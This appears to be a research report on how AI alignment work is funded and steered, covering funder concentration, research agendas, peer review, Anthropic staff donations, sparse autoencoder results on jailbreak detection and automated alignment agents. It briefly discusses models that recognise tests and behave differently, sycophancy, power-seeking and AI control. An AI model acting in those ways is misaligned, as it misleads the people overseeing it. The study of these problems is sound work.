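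One funder provides most of the philanthropic money for AI alignment research, but no research agenda has a similar share of the work. The power to judge ideas is harder to measure, but a small number of people decide most grants, and several of them advise more than one funder.

### The main research agendas

A research agenda is a line of work defined by a shared guess about what will solve the problem and shared methods for pursuing it. Most technical work on alignment belongs to one of five:

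- Training from human feedback: people judge a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those judgements, and they use its predictions to train the first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* called this method very common in 2023, and it is now a standard part of making a commercial chatbot.
- Interpretability: researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. They might look for signs that a model has recognised a test and is behaving differently because of it.
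- Evaluations: researchers set tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability or tendency, such as breaking into a computer network. An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous but does not make it safer.
- Oversight of stronger models: researchers look for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot check unaided, for example by having one model criticise another's answers. A related agenda, AI control, assumes that a model may be untrustworthy and looks for safeguards that would work anyway.
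- Theoretical foundations: researchers study idealised agents mathematically, to understand what a very capable system would do before anyone builds one.

### Who pays

The best public estimate of philanthropic funding is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund is a small grant platform that also appears in its own table. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. It gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

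| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million (72%) | $1,000 million (54%) |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million (13%) |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million (11%) | $200 million (11%) |
| Macroscopic | $30 million (5%) | $100 million (5%) |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million (5%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million (6%) | $64 million (3%) |
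| Seven others | $32 million (6%) | $138 million (7%) |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each participant's share and adding the squares. If we divide 1 by the result, we get the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the funders' shares. N is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. Although the table lists 13 funders, the money in 2026 is about as concentrated as it would be with three equal funders.

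Much of the apparent improvement in 2026 depends on money that may not arrive. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but had not published a list of them by November. Manifund's $250 million is an estimate, and without it Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62 per cent. The field has relied on a new donor's promises before. The FTX Future Fund announced about $160 million when it launched in 2022, and had paid out only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November.

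Some of the rows also overlap. Coefficient gives money to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants, and one of the other funds makes grants through Manifund. Moskovitz personally supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of a new fund, Lightcone Commons. Including those sums, he and Tuna account for about 56 per cent of the 2026 total. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied the rest of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and also funds Lightcone Commons.

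The table covers much more than technical alignment research, and nobody has published a reliable total for alignment alone. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks of all kinds, the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and Macroscopic's total includes animal welfare. Coefficient's 2025 figure combines $324 million from a fund for AI with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks more generally. Without the second fund, Coefficient's share for 2025 falls to 67 per cent. However, its public lists are incomplete. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, which is more than the lists show for the whole AI fund.

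### Governments and AI companies

Governments have become substantial funders since 2023. A history of the field compiled in 2026 from public records lists $764 million in individual grants and programmes, of which $339 million (44 per cent) came from eight government bodies. The largest sums were $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research. The compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

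That conclusion is probably wrong. The history includes only $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy, but Coefficient's own lists show $409 million for 2025 alone, which is more than all the government money in the history. Some of the government sums are also announced multi-year budgets that agencies may not have spent yet.

Publicly funded programmes do not always choose projects independently of AI companies. The UK institute's Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. AI Forge, a programme of two US government research agencies, may be more independent. It offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control.

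Spending inside AI companies is the largest unknown. Olson (2026), a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta, but these are one person's estimates from public information and are probably too low.

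Even a few hundred company researchers could substantially lower Coefficient's share of alignment funding, because AI researchers and the computing power they use are expensive. If the companies employed 300 alignment researchers in 2025 and spent $1 million on each, the total would rise by $300 million and Coefficient's share would fall from 72 to 47 per cent. The headcount and the spending per researcher are invented, but they show how Coefficient might provide most of the field's philanthropy without paying for most of its research.

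The companies give much less to outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at just over $10 million, about a fortieth of what Coefficient gave in 2025. Manifund reports that the fund now appears to be winding down.

### What researchers work on

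The same history gives the longest view of how the field's interests have changed. It sorts 323 events, such as the founding of an organisation, a major paper or a grant, into 18 lines of work. The events run from 2005 to June 2026, and each has a primary source. "Foundations and strategy", which covers theory, forecasting and broad thinking about humanity's future, fell from 67 per cent of events in 2005 to 2013 to 6 per cent in 2024 to 2026, when about 60 per cent concerned technical safety.

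By this measure, theory's share fell from 67 to 6 per cent because the rest of the field grew, not because theory shrank. The first period has only nine events, six of them theoretical. The last period is less than a third as long and has at least 82 events, and 6 per cent of 82 is about five. The compiler also warns that the counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched, and that recent years got much more attention.

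Other evidence suggests theory did lose ground. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had led work on theoretical foundations since the field's early days, moved to communications and policy in 2024. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the centre of broader strategic work, closed the same year.

One funder can quickly change the balance of alignment research. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* found that 68 per cent of Open Philanthropy's technical grants for 2024, which then totalled about $28 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's funding for all other technical safety work had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million.

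The 68 per cent is a weak guide to the field's long-term direction. It is better evidence of how much a single programme can matter when one funder is so large, because most of the evaluation grants came from one call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. The analysis took a few hours, and its author classified most grants by name alone and expected errors. Open Philanthropy has put its technical spending for 2024 at about $50 million, which is more than the analysis counted. If none of the missing grants were for evaluations, the evaluation share would be only 38 per cent. In 2025 Open Philanthropy announced a further $40 million for technical safety.

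Staff and papers are spread more widely than those grants. The table below uses the list of organisations in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, minus closed organisations and one duplicate. The paper figures come from a survey of all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, except for the last conference of 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts.

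| Agenda | Share of technical staff | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 20% | 28% |
| Evaluations | 16% | 2% |
| Training models to behave well | Not counted separately | 20% |
| Oversight of stronger models | Not counted separately | 7% |
| AI control | 2% | 0.4% |
| Theoretical foundations | 2% | 1% |

The staff figures are approximate, because the analysis gives each organisation only one label. It counts all 40 of Anthropic's staff as interpretability researchers, although many of the company's alignment staff do other work. If none of the 40 worked on interpretability, the field's share of all staff would fall to 13 per cent. A third of all staff are at organisations labelled "miscellaneous". Readers also objected that the analysis leaves out many academics who work on safety but do not belong to a safety organisation.

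The two columns differ most on evaluations. Organisations that test models, such as the UK institute and the nonprofit METR, mostly publish reports instead of conference papers. The survey also has a separate category for red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour), which accounts for 12 per cent of papers. So the low figure for evaluations does not mean that few people are doing them.

Interpretability is the largest agenda on both measures, but it is not dominant. It accounts for 28 per cent of papers, and Guth found that a similar share of Alzheimer's trials, 31 per cent, targeted amyloid. Amyloid's share of the very large trials was much higher, though, and the most expensive alignment experiments could be similarly concentrated. Those experiments take place inside AI companies, and nobody outside knows how the companies divide the money.

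Grants alone can be a misleading measure of funding for interpretability. The 2026 history finds only about $1 million in grants and concludes that scientific interest far exceeds funding. But it also records that investors put $50 million into one interpretability company, Goodfire, and it leaves out Anthropic's spending. The agenda is well funded, but much of the money comes from people who expect a product or a profit.

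Most of these agendas also assume that studying today's language models will help with much more capable systems later. If that is wrong, many apparently different projects could fail together, as the five large BACE trials did. This is one reason some researchers think the field has taken a wrong turn. Only the theoretical work clearly avoids the assumption, and it has about 2 per cent of the staff.

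The conference papers also suggest a limit to Coefficient's influence. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, 150 (about 16 per cent) had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. Most of the growth in published work has therefore come from researchers with no confirmed link. One donor still dominates the philanthropy that authors acknowledge. Across all years, Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers and the next philanthropic funder in ten. These figures understate the role of safety organisations, because some links are easy to miss and much of what these organisations produce never goes to a conference.

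### Who decides which work is good

Coefficient's staff, rather than outside panels like NIH's, find most of the projects it supports and decide which to fund. Manifund counts 43 grantmakers on Coefficient's AI teams, who would each be responsible for an average of $23 million in 2026. Longview had six AI grantmakers going into 2026, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give away about $40 million with roughly one full-time employee.

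Unlike the reviewers in Ruth Itzhaki's and Rachael Neve's accounts, professional grantmakers do not compete with applicants for the same grants. They can also decide quickly. But an applicant who fails to persuade Coefficient has few other places to ask for a large sum. *We're building grantmaking ai public funding infrastructure* says that experienced grantmakers share their opinions of projects in private conversations, which makes it harder for new funders, who never hear them, to disagree.

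Two funds use larger groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had 12 part-time recommenders in 2026, and Lightcone Commons has 15 evaluators. This brings in more opinions, but several people have roles at more than one funder. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund, Caleb Parikh advises it, and both are evaluators for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who founded the Tactical Opportunities Fund, is on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI. Counting funders therefore overstates the number of independent judgements, as counting drug companies did when they took advice from the same few professors.

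Many newcomers depend on the same funders. According to *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy funded four mentorship programmes, including MATS, which trains more than 100 aspiring researchers a year. MATS hosted the lead author on 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organisation. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* in Transformer, which is itself funded mainly by Coefficient.

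In September 2026 Coefficient transferred its grants for people changing careers, and money to fund them, to BlueDot. A newcomer can now take a BlueDot course, receive up to $200,000 from BlueDot to change careers, apply to BlueDot for a grant to start a project, and get an introduction to Coefficient or Longview. This support is generous for people who share BlueDot's priorities, but someone whose ideas do not appeal to BlueDot may struggle at several stages, although Manifund and a few other funders also make small grants.

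### Work that bypasses peer review

Much alignment research never goes through peer review. Researchers post papers online as preprints, or write for LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI. In 2025, the three conferences accepted 744 safety papers, while a keyword search found 3,813 safety preprints, about five for every accepted paper. The two counts are based on different definitions of safety, and some of the other preprints passed review elsewhere, so the true proportion of reviewed work is probably higher. But neither count includes forum posts or company reports.

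Transformer gives several reasons for this. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time for people who expect transformative AI within a few years. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have handed the job to ChatGPT. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, found that some researchers saw no need to publish more formally. One reason they gave him was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

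The lack of peer review can help or harm an unpopular idea. Researchers can still post their papers online if journals reject them, as journals did Itzhaki's papers on herpes. But popular work can also spread without criticism from outside the group that produced it. Some specialists in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream conferences. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people only after they have earned the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally.

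An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication and commented mainly on how they would look. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. This is only one person's account, but the incentive he describes is plausible at any company that sells the technology its researchers criticise.

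### Donations from Anthropic staff

Funding for alignment research may soon change substantially. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company has about 5,300 employees and matches their gifts of shares with shares of its own. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027.

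Only part of this money will go to AI safety, since the likely donors also care about global health and animal welfare. But if the founders gave a sixth of their pledge to AI safety over ten years, it would add nearly $1.9 billion a year, slightly more than all the funders in Manifund's table together expect to give in 2026. The shares could lose value, and the founders may give more slowly than they intend. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

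These donations would almost certainly reduce Coefficient's share of the money, but they might not add many people who decide independently what to fund. New donors with little time are likely to ask for advice, and *We're building grantmaking ai public funding infrastructure* expects Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to absorb much of the new money. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that Coefficient might grow a lot but that he does not expect it to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role".

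Anthropic's employees would also be giving from wealth that depends on the company's success, a financial interest that Coefficient's present backers have tried to avoid. Tuna and Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it. Coefficient gives away its shares in the AI companies it invests in, to keep its AI policy grants free of a financial interest. Anthropic's employees also chose to work there, so they probably find its approach to alignment more convincing than most people do. They could favour similar work, or overlook a group that wants to restrict the company, without acting in bad faith.

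Anthropic employees disagree with one another, and some may deliberately fund the company's critics. Even so, an organisation that evaluates Anthropic's models would have a conflict of interest if most of its income came from the company's staff. The Astralis Foundation avoids this conflict by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. But if the expected donations arrive, foundations with such a rule will control a much smaller share of the field's money.

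## Could an alignment agenda become entrenched in the same way?

No single agenda dominates alignment research, but most agendas assume that results from experiments on today's language models will carry over to much more capable ones. If anything is becoming entrenched, it is that assumption. Several alignment researchers think it already is entrenched, because people work on what they can measure and companies prefer answers they can use.

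This report draws the parallels with amyloid below; these critics do not base their case on Alzheimer's research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites psychology and the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, as precedents. A weak parallel with amyloid therefore does not count against what the critics say about alignment.

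### Looking where the light is

In December 2024 the theorist John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which opens with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers similarly choose problems that are easy to work on over the ones that need solving.

His main explanation does not require anyone to act in bad faith. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on how to make an AI system reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard but has no results, and she moves to another subject. Bob has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, although nobody can easily tell whether those results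 make AI less dangerous.

This kind of selection can reshape a field quickly. Suppose 100 people enter it, 50 to work on hard problems and 50 on easier ones. If 10 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second get enough results to stay, 5 and 30 people remain, and 86 per cent of those left work on easier problems. In this invented example, the field shifts without reviewers rejecting anything. In Alzheimer's research, one of Nikolaos Robakis's junior colleagues also left for a safer subject, but he left after reviewers had turned down his proposals.

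Wentworth's other explanation is psychological. A researcher glimpses the hardest part of a problem, sees no way to begin, turns back to an easier version, and justifies the switch afterwards. This probably happens, but Wentworth adds that people who do it will always find some rationalisation. That makes his claim nearly impossible to refute, since he can treat any defence of popular work as another rationalisation.

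The closest parallel with amyloid is the use of a convenient measurement, such as plaque on a scan, in place of the real goal. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain that alignment researchers also need substitutes, because nobody can safely put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead measure how models answer honesty tests, how deliberately flawed models behave, or what a model's internal computations look like. Someone then has to judge what those results imply about a more capable system, and Bowkis and colleagues think people's judgement on such questions is systematically unreliable.

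Wentworth assumes, rather than argues, that the popular work is useless, and refers readers to other essays, including one by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares argues that most research plans neglect a "sharp left turn", at which a system's abilities start to generalise much further while its alignment does not. If he is right, tests on weaker models could be badly misleading, though they are much more informative if abilities grow gradually. The charge that researchers are looking under the streetlight therefore depends heavily on how AI will develop, which evidence about their incentives cannot settle.

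### What companies could use

Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and has since left both. Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened?* that commercial usefulness gradually changed what people counted as alignment research. He calls the result "pragmatic alignment", meaning a community that justified its projects by their supposed effects on safety and almost never challenged anyone who misused such arguments.

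His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike had proposed ways to supervise AI systems whose work people could not check unaided, and they justified RLHF as a first step. It also turned language models into products. Ngo traces ChatGPT to two earlier OpenAI projects, InstructGPT and WebGPT, on which alignment researchers had worked. At DeepMind, Irving helped start the company's first large language model and then led work on a chatbot called Sparrow, which its developers presented as alignment research. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Anthropic's first paper proposed building a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to study alignment. According to Ngo, the next step, reliable supervision of stronger systems, more or less never happened.

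Christiano disputes part of this history. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo replies that OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained with feedback to one more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. But he passes on a colleague's objection that the small model had probably learned to please those particular raters. Companies with no interest in alignment would have wanted a good chatbot too, so it is hard to say how much alignment researchers sped up ChatGPT's arrival. Ngo relies partly on memory and on his reading of other people's motives, and he now favours theoretical work himself.

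Wentworth offers a simpler account of commercial influence. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI consults two safety thinkers. One believes that racing to build it is incompatible with safety, while the other's views can, with some effort, be read as permitting the race. The executive adopts the second thinker's views as company policy. The second thinker can then end up with most of the staff and computers without anyone suppressing the first.

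Drug companies also favoured one kind of answer, but a company whose drug fails in phase 3 usually has nothing to sell. An AI company can profit from a training method that makes a chatbot pleasant and obedient even if the method would not control a far more capable system, and the problem would not show up in its sales. In this respect, commercial pressure is more dangerous in alignment than it was in Alzheimer's research.

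A related warning is called "prosaic capture". As models become more powerful, companies hire more researchers to make their products safe. The work is interesting and increasingly important, so researchers have good reasons to take it. But if an underlying theoretical problem remains unsolved, fewer people will be thinking about it just as it becomes urgent. This forecast has no data behind it. It is consistent with the small share of staff who work on theory, but that share could also be small because theory has produced little.

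### Excuses and gatekeepers

Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis blamed failed trials on the dose, the timing or the type of amyloid-beta targeted. The nearest equivalent in Ngo's account is the idea of an "overhang". Some safety researchers argued that faster AI progress now would use up the easy gains and make later progress slower and less abrupt. This argument holds only if something else, such as the supply of chips, will limit progress later. Ngo complains that people assumed the limit was whatever they were not speeding up. Investment in chips has since soared, but defenders can always say that things would have been worse if nobody had used up the easy gains.

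That argument defended a strategy of building more capable AI, and no particular alignment technique depended on it. Alignment has not yet had anything like a failed phase 3 trial, so its researchers have had less to explain away. There is little evidence of how they would respond if a major agenda failed.

There is also little evidence on whether gatekeepers are biased. One funder provides most of the philanthropic funding, so a preference shared by its staff could do a lot of damage, but nobody has shown that they judge theoretical proposals more harshly than equally good empirical ones. Ngo does describe a small act of gatekeeping of his own. He voted strongly against an early forum post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and he now thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI.

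A comment under his essay is closer to the complaints of amyloid's dissenters. The commenter belongs to a research group that, in early 2023, discussed several ways to make language models more capable and decided not to publish them. He writes that the group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and that it might have grown and become famous if it had pursued those ideas. Like Ruth Itzhaki and Rachael Neve, he is describing his own disappointments, and funders may have had other reasons to refuse. But unlike theirs, his explanation doesn't require anyone to have been hostile, because funders cannot reward restraint that they never see.

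### The case for work that can be checked

One reviewer of Wentworth's essay replies that much of what he condemns is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on, since a drunk who searches a completely dark park will not find his keys either. The reviewer adds that most work in most fields is poor, so alignment should not have to meet a higher standard, and that the essay mainly reflects Wentworth's taste for the methods of physics. A more sympathetic reviewer finds the diagnosis insightful but thinks people could do great alignment research by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

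An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, argues that nearly all progress in deep learning came from experiments, intuition and crude fixes, and predicts that alignment will progress the same way. This is a fair reason to doubt purely mathematical plans, but it is weaker than it looks because alignment researchers, unlike people improving a model's abilities, often cannot measure whether they have succeeded.

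Defenders of empirical work can also argue that theory has already been tried, since it dominated the field's early years and even MIRI has moved away from it. Some theorists blame MIRI's isolation and poor organisation, not the ideas. They may be right, but this is the same kind of auxiliary assumption that sustained the amyloid hypothesis. The theoretical programme was also always tiny, so its poor results are hard to interpret, as were those of amyloid's underfunded rivals.

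Even Ngo thinks Christiano, on the empirical side, has turned out to be right on two important points. Christiano predicted that AI would improve much more gradually than Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, originally expected. He also took seriously the possibility that developers could build general AI without a fundamentally new understanding of intelligence. Gradual progress makes tests on weaker models more useful, though it does not rule out an abrupt change later.

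Empirical alignment research therefore gained its lead partly for good reasons, just as the amyloid hypothesis gained its lead partly from genetic evidence. Funders cannot infer from those reasons how large the lead should be now.

### Sparse autoencoders, a fashion that faded

The best evidence against entrenchment comes from interpretability, the largest agenda. From late 2023 many of its researchers worked on sparse autoencoders. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Many concepts overlap in the same numbers, so a single number rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original. In a simple version, training minimises:

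loss = Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + λ Σ|fⱼ|

Here the xᵢ are the original activations and the x̂ᵢ are the rebuilt ones. The fⱼ, called latents, are the entries in the longer list, and λ sets the penalty for using them. Researchers hope each latent will correspond to one recognisable concept.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against, so researchers compared designs largely by how accurately each rebuilt the activations with a given number of latents. This measure was a surrogate endpoint, like plaque on a scan in Alzheimer's research.

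In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published a more demanding test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help people to understand deception in AI systems, they should already do something useful that simpler methods could not. The team chose the task of detecting users' harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. For comparison they used a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation and adds up the result:

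score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
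| One latent | Could not fit the training examples | Much worse |
| About 20 latents | Good | Clearly worse |
| Latents after further training on chats | Good | Closed about half the gap |

The researchers had expected the opposite, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns and so should cope better with new prompts. Linear probes trained on the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder also did worse than probes trained on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The latents did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets. Correcting this may have helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

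Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups were getting similar ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match most of the apparent benefits. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Their promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a stronger method to compare against, and they published the failure anyway. Their project and Smith's are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

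*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a later study from a 2026 conference, used artificial data in which the true features were known. It reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. So a design could score well on the variation it explains, which is convenient to measure, yet miss most of the features researchers were looking for.

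DeepMind's team cut back its basic research on the method about a year and a half after it became popular, and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. The researchers were more open than most of the laboratories that failed to find Aβ∗56, even though they were reporting on a method they had put much of their own effort into.

However, they kept working on interpretability and moved to other ways of studying models from the inside, much as a drug company might replace a BACE inhibitor with an antibody and keep amyloid as its target. Changing course was also cheap, because they had no billion-dollar trial to write off. The episode is good evidence that alignment researchers will drop a disappointing tool quickly, but much weaker evidence about whether funders and companies would drop a disappointing agenda.

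### Cheap automated research

AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves, which could either widen the search or pour more effort into whatever is easy to score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide the best evidence so far. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, ten known faults to reduce in small language models. One was sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

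1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and a shared leaderboard of results.
2. It proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Once another AI system has approved the code, the agent trains the model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scores the trained model and adds the result to the leaderboard.

The score is based on how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closes on each test:

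share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The program combines the test scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per cent on a third scores 40 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 57. Chen and colleagues also used a test that the agents never saw and a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The best methods generally still performed well on both.

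For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers had addressed, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts.

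An agent still cost far less than a human researcher, about $4 an hour compared with $150. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, although the $4 does not include the computing needed to train the models.

Left to themselves, the agents tried a narrow range of methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power-seeking, 95 per cent used the same family of training techniques. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which the agents had read before they started. On two other faults, the agents did switch techniques when a different one scored better, but they may never try methods that get little attention in the literature.

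In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted an agent's method only if another AI system judged it sufficiently novel. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power-seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, so the people had been no more original than the agents were without this requirement. The novel methods did at least as well on the main score, but in the simulated conversations one did much better than the usual method and the other did worse. Funders can therefore easily get more variety from agents, but only if they ask for it.

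Research is more at risk of narrowing through the choice of problem than through the choice of method. Agents of this kind need a score to improve, and Chen and colleagues say that a new or rare fault without a test gives them nothing to work on. Suppose a funder divides $1 million equally between problems that have scores and problems that do not. At $150 an hour, each half buys about 3,300 hours of human work. If agents take over the scored half at $4 an hour, that half buys 125,000 hours, or 97 per cent of the total. The funder could instead buy the original 3,300 hours of scored work for about $13,000 and spend the rest on the unscored problems, nearly doubling the human work on them. Cheap automation could therefore widen the field or narrow it, depending on how funders use the savings.

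Researchers may drift towards scored problems even if funders do not push them. Those who rely on AI tools will tend to choose projects that the tools handle well, and since many researchers use the same few models, they may all drift in the same direction.

Bowkis and colleagues worry more about errors that nobody notices. AI agents share training data and often the same underlying model, so their mistakes are likely to be related. Suppose five studies each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.03 per cent, but if they share one blind spot, it is 20 per cent. Critics of amyloid made a similar mistake when they counted related trial failures as independent. In alignment, this mistake would make a system look safer than it is.

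Ngo's objection is instead that an AI system that is better at alignment research will also be better at making AI more powerful. Commercial interest is also relevant, because two of the three people who ran the experiment worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and Anthropic sells the model behind the agents. The results are a good reason to automate work on faults that people can already measure, but they are not evidence that agents can choose which faults matter.

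### Faster experiments without a final trial

Alignment researchers can find out they are wrong much sooner than Alzheimer's researchers could. The A4 trial of solanezumab ran for years, whereas the automated researchers trained and tested a model within hours. A run of overlapping failures like the BACE trials is also much less likely when a failed experiment takes an afternoon. But this advantage may shrink. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when AI systems work by themselves for days, and they expect that finding those faults will take many long runs.

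However committed Alzheimer's researchers were to the amyloid hypothesis, a placebo-controlled trial eventually showed whether treated patients declined more slowly. Such a test is more valuable than fast experiments. No alignment experiment yet measures the final outcome, which is whether a system much more capable than today's will behave as intended when it could do serious harm. Every current result is indirect evidence, closer to a plaque scan than to a patient's score on the CDR-SB.

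In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment the correction may come too late, because a developer relying on an overly favourable safety assessment could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Mistaken confidence in amyloid left patients without a treatment for years and exposed some to harmful drugs, but the field could still change direction afterwards.

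If powerful AI systems arrive soon, an alignment agenda will have less time to become entrenched, since few people will have spent 30 years on one idea. But a neglected agenda will also have less time to mature. More than three decades passed between the first statements of the amyloid hypothesis and an antibody that convincingly slowed decline. An alignment agenda that needs that long would be no use if powerful systems arrive within ten years. A short timeline is a reason to concentrate on work that could succeed soon, but it also makes a wrong choice harder to reverse.

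### Too scattered to finish anything

Alignment could also fail by spreading its researchers across too many approaches. Wentworth himself had hoped that the field would settle on a shared framework and then progress much faster. He objects to the approach that won, not to convergence itself. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD and letting them form a largely separate community. Separation would protect them from pressure to do popular work, but fewer outsiders would be there to point out their mistakes.

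Only about a dozen of the field's technical staff work on theoretical foundations. If theory needs a critical mass of researchers, that may be too few to find out whether it works, and a funder who gives every idea a token amount could spend years learning nothing about any of them.

Changing direction quickly can do similar harm, as giving up on antibodies before lecanemab would have done. Smith and colleagues admitted that it is extremely hard to tell whether a flaw in sparse autoencoders is fundamental or fixable, and pointed to a newer design that had already reduced some of the known problems. They therefore wanted some research to continue, with fewer people improving the convenient score and more trying to find out why the method failed at useful tasks.

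## Which safeguards against entrenchment have evidence behind them?

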